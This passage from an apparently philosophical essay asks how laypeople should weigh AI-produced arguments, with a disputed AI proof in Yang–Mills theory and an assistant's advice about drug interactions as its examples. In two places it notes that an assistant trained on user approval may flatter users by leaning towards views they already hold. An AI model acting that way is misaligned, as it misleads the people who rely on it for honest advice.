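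The dispute over Yang–Mills theory puts newspaper readers in much the same position as Brewer's jurors. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) quotes a passage from Arthur Jaffe and Witten's official problem statement that rules out "weak existence" as a solution unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory. Proofs of weak existence typically show that a series of finer and finer approximations has at least one limit, but not what that limit is like. Woit thinks OpenAI has proved only weak existence, while the committee judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem.

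A reader can confirm that the passage is there, but not whether the committee's stronger tests supply the missing properties. Credentials help somewhat, because Jaffe is on the committee and is unlikely to have overlooked a condition he helped to write. That is a reason to lean towards the committee, but a weak one for choosing a side in a technical dispute. Unlike a juror, she doesn't have to choose. Both sides accept that the mass gap remains open, and neither disputes that Lean accepts the code, so she can believe those two things and wait for more specialists to examine the rest.

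### Fields without an accepted test

Difficult physics is connected to things that laypeople can observe. Someone who can't follow quantum mechanics can see that computers work, and the engineers who build them rely on physicists. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that some fields, which he calls cognitive islands, have no such connection. Only someone with expertise in such a field can recognise an expert, because outsiders have no test of their own and the field isn't linked to another that has one. Ethics and the appreciation of art are plausible examples.

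Formal proof now gives outsiders a test in part of mathematics, where they once had little to go on. When a reader asked Woit about an AI-written paper on quantum gravity, he replied that a paper may be worth reading if it has a Lean-checked proof of a new and important theorem. He sees no such reason to read a long AI-written paper on physical theory. Theories of quantum gravity currently have little contact with experiment, so a layperson who asks which one is right may be able to check almost none of the important steps, even though physicists can still catch errors in each other's calculations.

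Nguyen thinks people on cognitive islands have some means of finding good advisers, but risk falling into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor judgment picks poor advisers because they seem sensible to her. They make her judgment worse, and she uses that weakened judgment to pick the next ones.

An AI adviser could speed this up. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes. If its training has rewarded answers that users like, it may lean towards the view she already holds, so she wouldn't have to look for advisers who agree with her. Consulting several AI systems may not help much if their developers trained them on similar text and feedback. The views of friends who know her father and made up their minds separately would be better evidence.

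However, an argument may be more useful here than in physics. The assistant might point out that her father dreads living among strangers more than he fears a fall. She can recognise this as important and weigh it, although no test will ever show whether she gave it the right weight. She would have to take a step in the Yang–Mills proof entirely on trust, whereas here she can assess the considerations herself, though she may judge them poorly.

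### Refusing to be moved

If a listener can't tell good arguments in a field from bad ones, perhaps she should let none of them affect her. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends something like this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading unorthodox books about ancient history. Each one convinced him, then its critics convinced him, and then the replies to the critics did. He decided that feeling convinced didn't show who was right, so he accepted what the archaeologists believed.

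In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that a person can still know something after meeting an argument against it, even if every step seems compelling and she can't find the flaw. One of Zeno's paradoxes, for example, concludes that a runner can never reach the end of a track, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Someone who can't find the flaw in this argument still knows that runners finish races, and her failure to find it mainly shows that she isn't an expert on infinite series.

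A simple calculation supports Alexander's view on questions where a listener's judgment is weak. Suppose she hears 1,000 arguments for surprising conclusions and, for simplicity, that 100 are sound and the other 900 are unsound with false conclusions. She finds 90 per cent of the sound arguments convincing and 70 per cent of the unsound ones. Only 90 of the 720 arguments that convince her are sound, so finding an argument convincing should raise her confidence in its conclusion from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If she believed every conclusion she found convincing, she would gain 90 true beliefs and 630 false ones.

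If she dismisses all of them, she misses those 90 truths, some of which may matter a great deal. One of the sound arguments might show, for example, that two of her medicines are dangerous together. A confidence of 12.5 per cent is far too low for her to believe this, but high enough to justify phoning a pharmacist. In such cases she should withhold belief but still make enquiries.

Alexander's policy also depends on which experts the listener follows. It works when she defers to archaeologists about archaeology. If she has grown up trusting the wrong authorities, the policy will lead her to reject every good argument against their errors. This is close to Levy's worry about people who extend trust they already have.

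Fantl's defence applies when the listener already knows something. It doesn't help much with Yang–Mills theory, because before OpenAI announced the proof, most people had no view on whether the theory existed. They may set the argument aside and still give the announcement as much weight as its source deserves. A person can consistently ignore an AI's reasoning on a subject she can't judge and still take seriously the fact that a system with a good record reached that conclusion.

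### Does an AI's bare word count as testimony?

That last step treats the AI as a source whose word can carry weight. Sparrow and colleagues deny that its output is testimony, because a machine can't take responsibility for it. Mathematicians express a similar concern in their rule that authors should understand the argument in their paper, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians who advise OpenAI describe this rule and point out that someone can now get a mathematical argument from an AI without being able to do any of this.

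Anyone who reads an ordinary paper relies partly on this rule, but a reader of OpenAI's 1,147 pages had no author to rely on. Woit complains that no physicist put their name to the manuscript, though he thinks physicists probably helped to produce it. Calling the manuscripts raw data fits the view that machines don't testify, since data are not assertions. But OpenAI also announced the conclusion in its own name, so it vouched for the theorem without offering an author who would answer for the steps.

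Another approach is to treat an AI's output as an instrument reading. People believe clocks, as Christensen and Kornblith pointed out, without supposing that a clock vouches for anything. They are entitled to because somebody set the clock and a wrong clock soon disagrees with others. The comparison fits a language model less well. The maker of a thermometer can state the range over which it works, but nobody can specify as clearly which questions a chatbot answers well. A chatbot may also give different answers when the same question is worded differently. And unlike a thermometer's readings, its answers may depend partly on what people like to hear if its developers trained it on people's approval.

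On a simpler view, the listener considers only how often a source's outputs of this sort are true, whether the source is a person, a company or a program. Zagzebski's definition of an authority, which includes GPS systems, is compatible with this view. But the listener needs to know which outputs to count. The Yang–Mills proof was one of OpenAI's long proofs, one of its Lean-checked proofs and one of its claims about physics. OpenAI's track record differed across these groups, and in October it had almost no track record in physics.

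The reliability view seems right about how confident the listener should be. Responsibility still matters to her, both because people who must answer for their mistakes take more care and because she needs someone who can explain and correct a mistake after it happens. People can take responsibility for a machine's output. The committee did so when it reported that the pure Yang–Mills theorem had passed its tests, but it explicitly declined to do so for the unassessed material.

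### When an argument disguises reliance on trust

Suppose the assistant gives its eight-step case for replacing medicine B with C to the patient in the waiting room, who can confirm only that she takes A and B. People use numbered steps and words like "therefore" when they want someone to see a point for herself. She reads the steps, finds nothing odd and agrees. But she has accepted the steps because the assistant stated them, just as she might have accepted the conclusion without them. The danger is that she now thinks she has judged the matter herself and feels less need to ask anyone else.

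An argument that a listener can't assess isn't always misleading. When a doctor explains a prescription, both usually understand that the patient will rely on the doctor's training. A salesman who takes a customer through an engine's specifications, asking her to agree at each point, may want her to think that she is making an expert decision. An assistant's answer misleads in the same way if its form suggests that the listener can judge it when she can't, even if nobody intended this.

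The usual reply is that giving an argument exposes its source to people who can judge it. The Yang–Mills case supports this. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", which is physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. For a month, outsiders could read that phrase but not the theory behind it. When the committee released the remaining text, Woit saw that the theory has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that accounts for the masses of many particles. He concluded that the theory had nothing to do with the Standard Model. People who can't follow the text can now read his objection and watch for an answer. After the committee published the Lean code, other groups began deriving explanations from it with AI agents within hours.

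Making an argument public protects the listener only if a competent person reads it and she hears the result. Woit mentions that Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had also claimed a proof of Yang–Mills existence and had been posting their work openly, and he describes the proof as tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Until somebody checks those pages, a layperson has little more reason to believe the claim than if the two had only announced it. An assistant's private answer gets even less scrutiny, because nobody else will see it unless the patient shares it.

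An honest presentation would therefore make clear what the patient is taking on trust and make the steps easy to show to someone else. The table shows what the assistant could add for the patient at home, with the leaflet and the laboratory's letter.

| Steps | What the assistant could add |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4: she takes A and B, and her kidney result is below the leaflet's limit | Where to find the warning in the leaflet and the figure in the letter, so that she can confirm both |
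| 5: the pair triples the risk of bleeding | That she can't confirm this herself, that a pharmacist can look it up, and that she should ask how common serious bleeding is on A alone |
| 6 and 7: C doesn't interact with A in this way and works as well as B | That a pharmacist can check the interaction, while the comparison with B also needs her doctor's judgment |
| 8: nothing else outweighs this | That it knows only what she typed, that it hasn't asked about past illnesses, and that it hasn't considered replacing A or lowering a dose |

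These additions are also statements by the assistant. If it told her that a claim came from a reference work when it had made the claim up, she would be worse off than with an unmarked list. A developer could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program compare each quotation with its stated source. It would also be safer to tell her who can check a step than to display the system's confidence, since arbitrary confidence labels swayed people in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

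The assistant could also recommend asking about the combination, which steps 1 to 4 support, and mention C only as one possibility for the doctor to consider. The patient could then act on the part she has checked, and an error about C would do much less harm.
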